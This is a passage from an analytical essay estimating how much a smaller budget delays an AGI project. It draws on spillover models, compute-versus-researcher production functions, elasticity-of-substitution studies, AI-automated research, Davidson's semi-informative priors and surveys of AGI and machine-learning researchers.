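So far each project has had to do all its own research. In practice it also gets spillover from everybody else. Suppose a share s of a large project's progress comes from outside, and that outsiders' work arrives at the same rate whatever the project spends. A budget cut then slows only the remaining 1 − s, and the project takes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k^λ)

times as long. For a budget a hundred times smaller, this gives:

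| Share of progress from outside | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times as long | 10 | 3.2 |
| Half | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

The multiplier can never exceed 1/s. If nine-tenths of the useful ideas come from outside (s = 0.9), a project that would have taken 20 years takes about 22 on a hundredth of the budget, and the value of λ hardly matters. The project finishes a little later than the field does. Its researchers still have to understand the outside work and fit it into their design, and they are unlikely to be first, because the people who supply most of the ideas can use them too.

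The outside share is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues quote a team of economists, led by Nicholas Bloom, that wanted to compare the falling price of light with the research behind it. The team gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and nobody knew how to add up the relevant research. AGI poses the same problem because a language-model project depends on chip design, mathematics and decades of published work on neural networks. The share also differs between designs, and a symbolic project is closer to the top row of the table than a small language-model project is.

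### Researchers and computers together

Research needs computers as well as people, and a project has to divide its money between them. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled the output of AI research as

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is overall productivity (no longer the level of technology).

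Douglas and Verstyuk derived the 0.2 from how US firms in scientific research and development divide the value they add, rather than from AI data. In a competitive market, a formula of this type implies that each input earns a share of the proceeds equal to its exponent. About 80% of the value these firms add goes to employees, which gives researchers an exponent of 0.8. Douglas and Verstyuk assigned the other 20% to computing power, but they say 0.2 may be too high because that remainder also pays for things such as energy.

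This explains why AI output has grown much more slowly than computing power. Computing resources double about every two years, so they grow about 32-fold in ten years. The formula raises 32 to the power 0.2, which gives a doubling of output. The number of papers and patents on AI has in fact doubled about every ten years. This calculation leaves out any growth in the number of researchers. If the number of researchers had also doubled over the decade, the formula would give about 3.5 times the output.

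With only the average of A left to adjust, the formula accounts for between 66% (image recognition) and 93% (patents) of the variation, and the funding cuts of the "AI winters" do not stand out. This fit is respectable for such a simple model, and much better than assuming that output doubles every two years along with computing power. But steadily rising curves are fairly easy to match, and the formula misses some differences. Results on standard AI tests have doubled every two and a half to three years, and patents have grown equally fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI has taken a growing share of all computing, but their model keeps that share constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

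In the formula, staff matter far more than machines for a project that has to accumulate a fixed amount of output. The project takes 2.5 times as long with a hundredth of the computing power, and 40 times as long with a hundredth of the staff, if the other input stays the same. Cutting both to a hundredth makes it take 100 times as long, but that is not evidence for λ = 1, because Douglas and Verstyuk assumed there was no duplication when they chose exponents that add up to 1.

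The leading AI companies divide their money differently from an average research firm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two-thirds went on compute, the same reasoning would give exponents of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for researchers. A project with a hundredth of the compute would then take 22 times as long, and one with a hundredth of the staff would take less than 5 times as long. The exponents of 0.2 and 0.8 probably suit a small group working on theory better than they suit a language-model company.

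### Can good researchers make up for missing experiments?

Douglas and Verstyuk's formula also sets in advance how easily one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead tried to measure this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company uses σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, people and compute can replace each other fairly well. When it is near 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

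A project with the same staff as a large one, but only a hundredth of its compute for experiments, takes 2.8 times as long if σ is 2.58, 10 times as long if σ is 1, and 100 times as long if σ is 0. These figures assume that researchers and compute matter equally to the large project and that there is no duplication.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted their spending towards compute. From this shift, they estimated that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) was 2.58. This estimate suggests that researchers can replace many experiments with careful thought.

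They then tried a second version, based on the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically no different from 0. If this version is right, researchers can't make up for a shortage of large experiments.

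Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version because, as they acknowledge, it holds the number of large experiments constant across companies and years. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The first version is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, σ fell to 0.89, below the dividing line.

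The argument has continued without better data. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply in their second version that better methods also improve the largest models, and experiments have to match those models, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. The underlying disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

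If researchers and compute are only moderately hard to substitute for each other, the limit may be far off. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is about 0.83. Under that formula, with compute held constant, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up AI software progress at most about thirtyfold.

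Cunningham and colleagues propose settling the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that the answer depends on the design. A group trying to improve on the largest language models probably has to test its ideas at close to full size. A group looking for a learning algorithm that works on modest hardware, as in Byrnes's example, can test its ideas with little compute, so its lack of chips may not slow it much.

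### When AI models do the research

A small project can now pay for an AI model to do some of its research, while the company that made the model covers the cost of training it. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues collected, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Researchers at Anthropic reported about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

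Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reported that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so progress has probably sped up by much less. But even a doubling would be valuable, because in the simplest model with λ = 0.5, a project would have to quadruple its research budget to double its speed.

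AI models may also reduce the need for compute if they choose experiments better than people do. Favaro and Clark compared decisions about AI research made by people and by Anthropic's models. Models released in 2025 beat the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat them 64% of the time. If a model's choices made each experiment twice as informative, a project would need half the compute for the same findings. Whitfill and Wu left open whether good choices could save as much when the experiments have to be near the size of the largest models.

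If AI models did all the research, a constant budget would buy more of it every year. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Chip performance per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so a dollar would buy 4.8 times as much of this kind of work as it did the year before. Both projects' research effort would then grow at the same rate without any increase in spending. As when budgets grow, the smaller budget would add a limited number of years instead of multiplying the timeline. For a project with a hundredth of the money, the limit is about three years.

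This assumes, first, that none of the work still needs people. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks only humans can do limits how fast research can go. If that share is a tenth and no task can replace another, cheap AI labour can speed up research at most tenfold. If tasks can partly replace each other, as in Tadepalli's main calculation, the limit is about 370-fold. In both cases the maximum speed is proportional to the number of human researchers, so near the limit, having fewer of them again multiplies the time a project needs.

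It also assumes that the small project can rent the same models as everyone else. But a company can use a new model for its own research months before selling it, or never sell it. Tadepalli cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which found that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a project that gets each model six months late works with AI that can only handle tasks about 38% as long as the newest models can. Spillover may also shrink if companies keep secret the methods their models discover.

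AI could also speed up AI research, and whether progress then accelerates or slows down depends on whether returns are above or below 1. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies need a month and a half and progress accelerates, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

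It is uncertain which of these applies today. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to make research 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's reported fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points its models had risen since February 2025, comes to 9% a point, a figure Cunningham and colleagues expect to rise. Tadepalli found acceleration in 49% of simulations that drew on the range of published estimates, but warns against reading this as a probability.

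Budgets would still matter in a self-sustaining acceleration. In Forethought's accelerating example, efficiency doubles faster and faster until, on paper, it becomes infinite after eight months. A project with a tenth of the computers can run only a tenth as many copies of the AI, so each doubling takes ten times as long and the same progress takes 80 months, unless the larger project publishes its findings.

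## When nobody knows how much effort is needed: estimating the odds from past effort

We can use the multipliers for a search to work out how much longer a small project will take than a large one, but not when either will finish, because nobody knows how much research AGI needs in total. We do know roughly how much effort has gone into AI since the 1950s, and that decades of this effort did not produce AGI.

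Tom Davidson turned these two facts into probabilities in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and received one update a year, on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet, and asks what this person should have believed in 2021. To pass Davidson's test for AGI, software must also cost no more than a human doing the same work. In a review of forecasting models for Epoch AI by Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), Davidson's was the best-rated of those that take an "outside view", meaning that they reason from general track records and ignore how AI works.

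### Failed years as evidence

Suppose that every year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a rule for this kind of problem to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. From 1956 to 2020 there were 65 years without AGI, so the chance of AGI in 2021 would be 1/67, or 1.5%, and the chance by the end of 2036 would be about 20%.

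Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about a hard research problem. Anyone who had used it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Davidson's remedy amounts to adding more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and X − 1 imaginary failures, the chance on the first trial is 1/X. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is

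1/(X + n)

Davidson's central value for X is 300. After 65 failures, the chance of another failure in 2021 is 364/365, in 2022 it is 365/366, and so on up to 379/380 in 2036. Multiplying these 16 fractions gives 364/380, because the other terms cancel. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/380, or 4.2%.

The 65 failures make little difference to this result. They lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. Someone who starts at 1/300 expects to wait 299 years for an even chance of success, so 65 years of failure don't surprise them. Davidson concludes that a long run of failures can't by itself justify an estimate below about 5% for 2036. Anyone with a lower estimate must either have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on other evidence.

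The number of imaginary successes, v, can also be changed to make failures lower the estimate faster or slower. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/(X + n/v). If the chance starts at 1/100, then after 100 failures it is 1/200 with v = 1, 1/300 with v = 0.5 and 1/110 with v = 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, mainly because other values seem to make the estimate change too much or too little after failures. At X = 300, the choice within this range hardly matters, since the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with v = 0.5 and 4.2% with v = 1.

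### Where the 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters much more. Davidson looked for it in four kinds of precedent.

| Precedent | Suggested chance per year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | at least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
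| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

Davidson finds the first row the most informative. It draws on 11 scientific and technical advances, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 are successes, so the cautious figure allows for efforts that failed. The data on conjectures are the best, but solving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

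Across that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, likewise stresses how strongly the choice of precedents affects the answer. (It gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which looks like a slip, since 4% is the chance by 2036.)

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which 20,000 people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years worked so far and as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop any one AI system. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036.

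| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting researchers raises the odds because AI has grown faster than most fields. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for research in the United States since 1930, would get the same odds as under the calendar-year rule. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, total effort grows by 1% about 2.5 times as often as in the average field, so each year counts as 2.5 ordinary ones. The 65 past years become about 161 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 new trials. The rule then gives 40/(300 + 161 + 39), or 8%. The odds only double,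 rather than rising 2.5 times, because counting this way also adds past failures.

Compute has grown faster still. Its price fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036, with much higher spending as well. To compare compute with research, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better methods had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The compute needed had halved between five and six times while total research effort roughly doubled, so Davidson counted about five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of research. Even so, each year since 1956 counts as about three ordinary years, and this method gives a probability of 11%.

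The central figure of 15% is higher because Davidson averaged this method with three others, two of which leave out most of the past failures. Those two start counting only when the largest training run passes 10^21 operations, roughly what Davidson thought a brain-sized system would need to run for two weeks. On that assumption, nobody had a serious chance of building AGI until shortly before 2020, so the earlier failures are weak evidence of how difficult it is.

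Davidson's overall estimate gave each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson then adjusted these weights by how well each assumption fit the failures up to 2020, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

### What the rule implies for a single project

Davidson's probabilities are for the whole field. The figures below for single projects follow from the same rule, but they are not Davidson's.

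If a trial is a 1% rise in total effort, a project has to keep growing to keep getting trials at the same rate. A project with constant staff has done twice as much work after 20 years as after 10, but needs another 20 years to double its total again. Between year a and year b it gets

ln(b/a) / ln(1.01)

trials. That is about 139 between years 10 and 40, and about 56 between years 40 and 70. To get another 139 after year 40, the project would have to continue until year 160.

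The next table converts these counts into chances of success in each period, assuming the project has failed until then. It counts from the end of the first year and uses the first-trial probability that Davidson chose for the entire field. That probability is far too high for a small team, so only the trend matters.

| Period | Trials (1% rises) | Chance of success | Chance if each year is a trial |
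|---|---|---|---|
| Years 10 to 40 | 139 | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Years 40 to 70 | 56 | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| Years 70 to 100 | 36 | 2.1% | 7.5% |

The number of staff doesn't appear in the formula. Ten people and a thousand people both get 139 trials between years 10 and 40, as long as neither project grows. The larger project's advantage is that its total is always a hundred times as large, which puts it 463 trials ahead. The smaller one can reach the same total only by working a hundred times as long. (If researchers duplicate each other's work, the lead shrinks in proportion to λ, but the 139 stays the same.)

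Extra money late in a project's life therefore buys fewer trials than its managers might expect. If the project doubles its staff in year 40, it gets 92 trials over the next 30 years instead of 56. To match the 139 trials of the previous 30 years, it would need to quadruple its staff.

In Davidson's example for the AI field, if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year for the first 150 years and then stays constant, the chance that AGI still hasn't been developed is 67% after 150 years and 51% after 10,000. Under the calendar-year rule, the chance after 10,000 years is only 3%.

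All of this assumes that each 1% rise in effort is equally likely to succeed. Davidson derives this from two other assumptions. The first is that ideas get harder to find, in the weak sense that β is above zero, so the level of technology rises as a power of total effort. The second is that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. The second assumption suits someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs a thousand researcher-years or a billion, and so has no reason to think that going from one thousand to two thousand is more likely to succeed than going from one million to two million.

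If each researcher-year were an equal trial instead, a ten-person project would get 300 trials in each 30-year period, and its odds would decline as slowly as in the last column of the table. Davidson rejected this definition, partly because of the results it gives when a field grows exponentially. It puts most of the probability into a few decades, and even after a thousand years of failure, the odds of success in the next year are as high as ever. Neither problem arises for a project with constant staff, so the steep decline in such a project's odds is less secure than Davidson's results for the field. The decline rests mainly on the argument from ignorance about how much effort AGI needs.

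### Ten people in a field of thousands

A small team can also count its work towards the field's total, since it reads what others publish. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. If there were ten in 1956 and the number grew by the same percentage each year, the total by the end of 2019 was about 195,000 researcher-years. One trial was then a further 1%, or 1,950 researcher-years, which would take a ten-person team 195 years and the whole field, at its 2019 size, about a month.

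If the team works for all 16 years to 2036, it raises the chance that anybody builds AGI by less than 1 in 20,000. The chance that this team builds it is similarly small. Even if AGI were certain to arrive and every researcher were equally likely to take the last step, the team would have a 1 in 2,240 chance of building it.

These figures treat all researchers as equally productive and all their work as relevant. A team with an unusual design might reasonably discount most of the 195,000 researcher-years because they went into methods it considers dead ends. Those years would then also have contributed little to its own design, so the team would be closer to the isolated project in the previous table.

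### Is a year of research really a trial?

The obvious objection to the framework is that attempts at an invention don't all have the same chance of success, as throws of a die do. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many had tried. When Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each test may have had a roughly equal chance of success, but only because others had already worked out the physics and built earlier lamps. A constant chance per trial may describe the last stage of a search reasonably well, but it describes the preceding decades poorly.

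Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but says it makes little difference to the result. In one alternative model, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The odds start near zero, rise for some decades and then slowly fall. If this model and the simple one give the same chance of success in the first 100 years, they differ by less than a factor of two after about 35 years. Requiring two achievements raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%.

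This answer works only for somebody who has no idea how many achievements are still missing and so must allow that it might be only one. Under Laplace's optimistic rule, the chance by 2036 falls from 20% if one achievement is missing to 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. Members of a project usually have some opinion about which parts of their design don't work yet, and they would do better to use it than to count years.

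A related complaint is that the length of a trial is arbitrary. This is a fair criticism of Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years if each trial lasts a year, and 99% if each lasts a month. Davidson avoids the problem by first choosing the chance over a long period, such as 25% in a century, and then working out the chance per trial, so shorter trials have proportionally lower odds. The central estimate still ranges from 4% to 15%, depending on whether trials are measured in years, researchers or compute.

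The objection that the result depends on the first-trial probability is harder to answer, and Davidson doesn't really dispute it. When this probability is small, doubling it nearly doubles the result, so the result largely reflects the initial assumption. The framework does at least show where people disagree. Two people who put AGI by 2036 at 1% and 9% may have applied the same rule to the same failures since 1956, but started with different views of how hard the problem was. The failures bring their estimates a little closer, because they lower the more optimistic person's yearly chance by a larger proportion.

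### What has happened since 2021

Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI was to AGI, including what existing systems could do and how fast they were improving. The result was meant as a starting point for readers to adjust. In 2021 Davidson thought they should lower the odds of AGI in the next few years, because AI was far from matching people at tasks such as writing a novel, running a company or doing scientific research. For readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

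The same arithmetic shows why nobody should use these probabilities today. Under the calendar-year rule, the five years without AGI from 2021 to 2025 lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. In those years, language models went from writing passable paragraphs to setting records in mathematics and doing part of the research at the companies that build them. The rule can't account for this progress, because it counts each year without AGI as one more failure, just like a year in the 1970s.

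Spending on training runs has also grown faster than forecast. Davidson's central case assumed that the most expensive run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, and the cautious case assumed $100 million. The largest run in 2020 cost about $4.6 million. At Epoch AI's reported growth rate of 3.5× a year, the cost would have passed $100 million around 2023 and $1 billion around 2025. Davidson's most aggressive case, $100 billion by 2036, raised the average of the compute-based estimates from 15% to 20%. That adjustment corrects only the inputs and doesn't account for what the money produced.

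By late 2026 it was no longer clear whether to record the latest trial as a success or a failure. If Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman are right that AGI has arrived, the run of failures is over. If they are wrong, most of the evidence about how near AGI is now comes from what the systems can do, and Davidson's isolated observer does not have that evidence.

The method is still somewhat useful for a project with its own design and no accepted measure of progress. A funder who knows only that such a project has employed ten people for 30 years is in much the same position as Davidson's observer. The project's failure so far is weak evidence that its design can't work. But if the funder shares Davidson's uncertainty about how much effort is needed, another 30 years with the same number of staff should look much less promising than the first 30 did. A test that showed the design improving would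 be better evidence than the project's past effort or its lack of success.

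## What AGI researchers expected extra money to do

For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers held in Washington in March 2009. They asked when AI would reach four milestones and how vastly more money would change those dates. Most respondents thought it would make little difference.

### The survey

Eleven of the 21 people worked or studied at universities, six of them as PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The others were a senior administrator at a non-profit and a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

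The first milestone was the Turing test, which an AI passes by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a human. The others were solving problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel Prize-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. For each milestone, respondents gave a best-guess date and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would reach it. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

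Respondents then had to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typo, some of them read $1 billion instead. AI Impacts reports that the extra money changed the predictions by only a few years.

Five years is a very small gain for $100 billion. Suppose the world was spending $100 million a year on AGI research in 2009 (an invented figure), so that $100 billion would have been a thousandfold increase. If AGI only needed more compute, the delay rule with today's price halving time of 1.7 years would bring it forward by 17 years. If AGI needed new ideas and the duplication exponent λ were 0.5, the search would go 32 times faster, and the 31 years from 2009 to 2040 would shrink to one. A five-year gain implies a λ of about 0.03, or 0.08 for somebody who read the sum as $1 billion, compared with the estimate of 0.39 from computer chess.

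Part of the gap exists because nobody can train a thousand times as many researchers in a year or two. But the respondents evidently thought that AGI depended mainly on something money couldn't buy quickly.

### Their reasons

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article summarising the respondents' comments, reports that many of the 21 thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which a few dedicated and capable people would make without massive funding. One wrote that "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment." This is a good reason to doubt the value of a huge sum, but budgets still matter because nobody knows in advance who those few people are. Paying more researchers makes it more likely that the right ones are working on AGI instead of earning a living some other way.

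Several respondents expected massive funding to slow the field, because scholars would turn their attention to making money and to administration. Another thought the funding would make the field more corrupt and more hostile to dissent in the long run.

One respondent argued that people would build AGI with tools developed from earlier tools, and that each generation of tools would need time to mature, even in a crash programme. If that is right, there is a minimum time that no budget can shorten. The k^λ rule leaves this out, since under it a big enough budget can make a search as short as you like. The minimum depends partly on who makes the tools. A small AGI project can't speed up the chip industry, but funding of $100 billion a year probably could have.

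Many respondents also feared that funders would choose badly. Several pointed out that well-funded efforts built around a single approach had failed before, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. They recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches. This objection is about how funders would spend the money, and it implies that spreading the money more widely would help, unless the groups all fail for the same reason.

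The advice doesn't work for $100 billion a year, though. At $1 million per group, that would pay for 100,000 groups, but even in 2019 only about 22,400 people published AI research. Some of the scepticism may have arisen because the field was too small to use so much money.

### Did the respondents have a reason to say this?

Goertzel and colleagues argue that the doubts about funding were very likely sincere, because the people expressing them had the most to gain from more funding. This is a fair point about honesty, but the respondents' interests were more mixed than it suggests. A crash programme would probably have backed one approach, and most of the 21 could expect it to be somebody else's. Several of them recommended modest grants for many different groups, the policy most likely to fund their own work. The survey's designers also had a stake, since Ben Goertzel was running an AGI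 project.

The researchers at the conference may also have sincerely underestimated how much money AGI needed. Anyone still working on AGI in 2009 had chosen to do so with very little money. People who thought the problem needed enormous budgets had good reason to work on something else, so they were less likely to attend.

AI Impacts also cautions that people at an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic about dates than other experts. The evidence on this is mixed. At a 2006 conference, 41% of a group of academic AI researchers said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. But in a later poll, described in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, people from AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, the same as the median for all the experts polled.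 Neither poll asked about funding, so the sample's views about money could have been unusual even if its views about dates were not.

The sample is also very small, and it was not random. Even in a random sample, if 15 of 21 people shared an opinion, the true share in the wider group could easily be anywhere between half and 86%. The funding result is more reliable than the dates in one respect, because it compares two answers from the same person. Somebody who is too optimistic about AGI will probably be too optimistic with or without the money, and much of that error cancels out.

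### What machine-learning researchers answered later

AI Impacts has put a similar question to a different group, people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over roughly the past decade if one input had been scarcer. The table gives the median answers from its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), where between 59 and 71 people answered each part, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had 738 respondents in all.

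| Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |

These researchers thought money mattered a good deal. Their answers about the number of researchers imply a λ between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the estimate from computer chess. By the same calculation, their answers about funding imply an exponent between 0.62 and 0.74. If that exponent held over a much wider range of budgets, a project with a hundredth of the money would take about 17 to 30 times as long.

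This extrapolates far from an answer about halving a whole field's funding. A field that loses half its money can drop its least promising work first, whereas a project with a hundredth of the budget may be unable to run some experiments at all. On the other hand, a small project still benefits from other groups' research, while a whole field has no comparable outside group to rely on.

The answers also seem somewhat inconsistent. In the question about computing costs, the compute a dollar buys gradually falls behind what it really bought, ending at a quarter as much and averaging about half over the period. Halving a lab's funding also halves the compute it can afford, and leaves less money for staff, so it should reduce progress at least as much. The median respondent thought it would reduce progress less. One possible explanation is that cheap computers also helped AI in ways that no lab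 paid for, for example by putting more text and images online.

Some respondents may have misread the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, repeated it in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and found suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, along with wide disagreement about every input. The 2016 wording may also have influenced answers, since it gave 50% and 20% as examples.

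In the 2023 survey, respondents again judged that a slower fall in computing costs would have hurt AI progress the most. But in the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues noted that the answers were fairly even across the five inputs, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress. The journal version omits this remark. Using data on AI results, Douglas and Verstyuk instead concluded that the falling cost of computing was the dominant factor, although human researchers also contributed. Their data deserve more weight than the survey answers, which are guesses about a hypothetical past, but their result depends on a formula whose exponents they took from other industries.

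Two other surveys found views closer to those of 2009. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and as a priority if they had more funding. That supports the view that people are scarcer than machines, but it also shows that researchers would use extra money to hire. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported by Futurism, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Companies keep changing their methods as they scale, so nobody is likely to test that opinion directly.

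The 2009 and later answers don't strictly contradict each other. Halving a field's funding could reduce its progress by a third even if multiplying the funding by a thousand would mostly waste the money. The two groups were also considering different kinds of work, since the machine-learning researchers were assessing past years in which neural networks had improved as they got bigger, while the AGI researchers were thinking about a future system that nobody knew how to design.

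### How the forecasts turned out

A program passed one version of the Turing test well before 2040. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then pick out the human. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

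This was an easier test than the one the 2009 respondents had in mind. When some of them asked what "Turing test" meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so it would be surprising if none passed the one-hour version before 2040.

AI has also passed the third-grade milestone, much as predicted by one respondent, who thought it might come first, through advances in language processing, without anyone creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child. It is harder to tell whether AI has done Nobel-quality science, because the survey had no test for it.

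Later forecasters had far more evidence but didn't do obviously better. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By late 2026, AI was producing results of both kinds. Machine-learning researchers can be wrong by two decades about what AI will do, so their guesses about how much funding contributed to its progress also deserve some caution.

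None of this shows that the AGI-09 respondents were wrong about funding. They made one forecast assuming funding stayed as it was and another assuming $100 billion a year, and neither assumption held. AGI research remained poorly funded for years after 2009, and the large investments that came later went mostly into language models.

Suppose the $100 billion a year had arrived in 2009. Drawing a straight line between the respondents' dates gives about a 20% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2025 without the money. The chance would be 30% if the money brought every date forward by five years, and 50% if it brought them forward by 15. A pass in 2025 therefore favours the 15-year estimate over the five-year one by only 5 to 3. Even this assumes that the test was as hard as the respondents believed. It may have been easier, in which case AI could have passed early on a modest budget.

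Budgets and progress may also affect each other. Investors put more money into language models partly because earlier, cheaper ones had worked. Compute was getting cheaper over the same period, so the models would have improved somewhat even on constant budgets.

Jones and Bergen's experiment includes a comparison in which the training budget doesn't change. Without the instructions to play a person, the same GPT-4.5 passed as the human only about 36% of the time. Adding the instructions, about a page of text that cost almost nothing to write, doubled its score. The higher score required both the instructions and an expensive model that could follow them. One of the 2009 respondents had said that a program would need to fake a lot of human quirks to pass.

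The respondents' view of money also depended on how they expected AGI to be built. A strong majority favoured designs that combined many approaches, and no single technique had more than a few supporters. If the main difficulty is combining a dozen methods, a few good theorists may well be more useful than a large amount of computing hardware. The programs that passed the test instead relied mainly on neural networks, one of the techniques listed in the survey, and were trained at great expense. The early success of language models is therefore weak evidence about what a larger budget would do for a project that still follows the kind of design most of the 21 respondents preferred.

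## Small projects that ran for decades: Cyc, Soar, NARS and OpenCog

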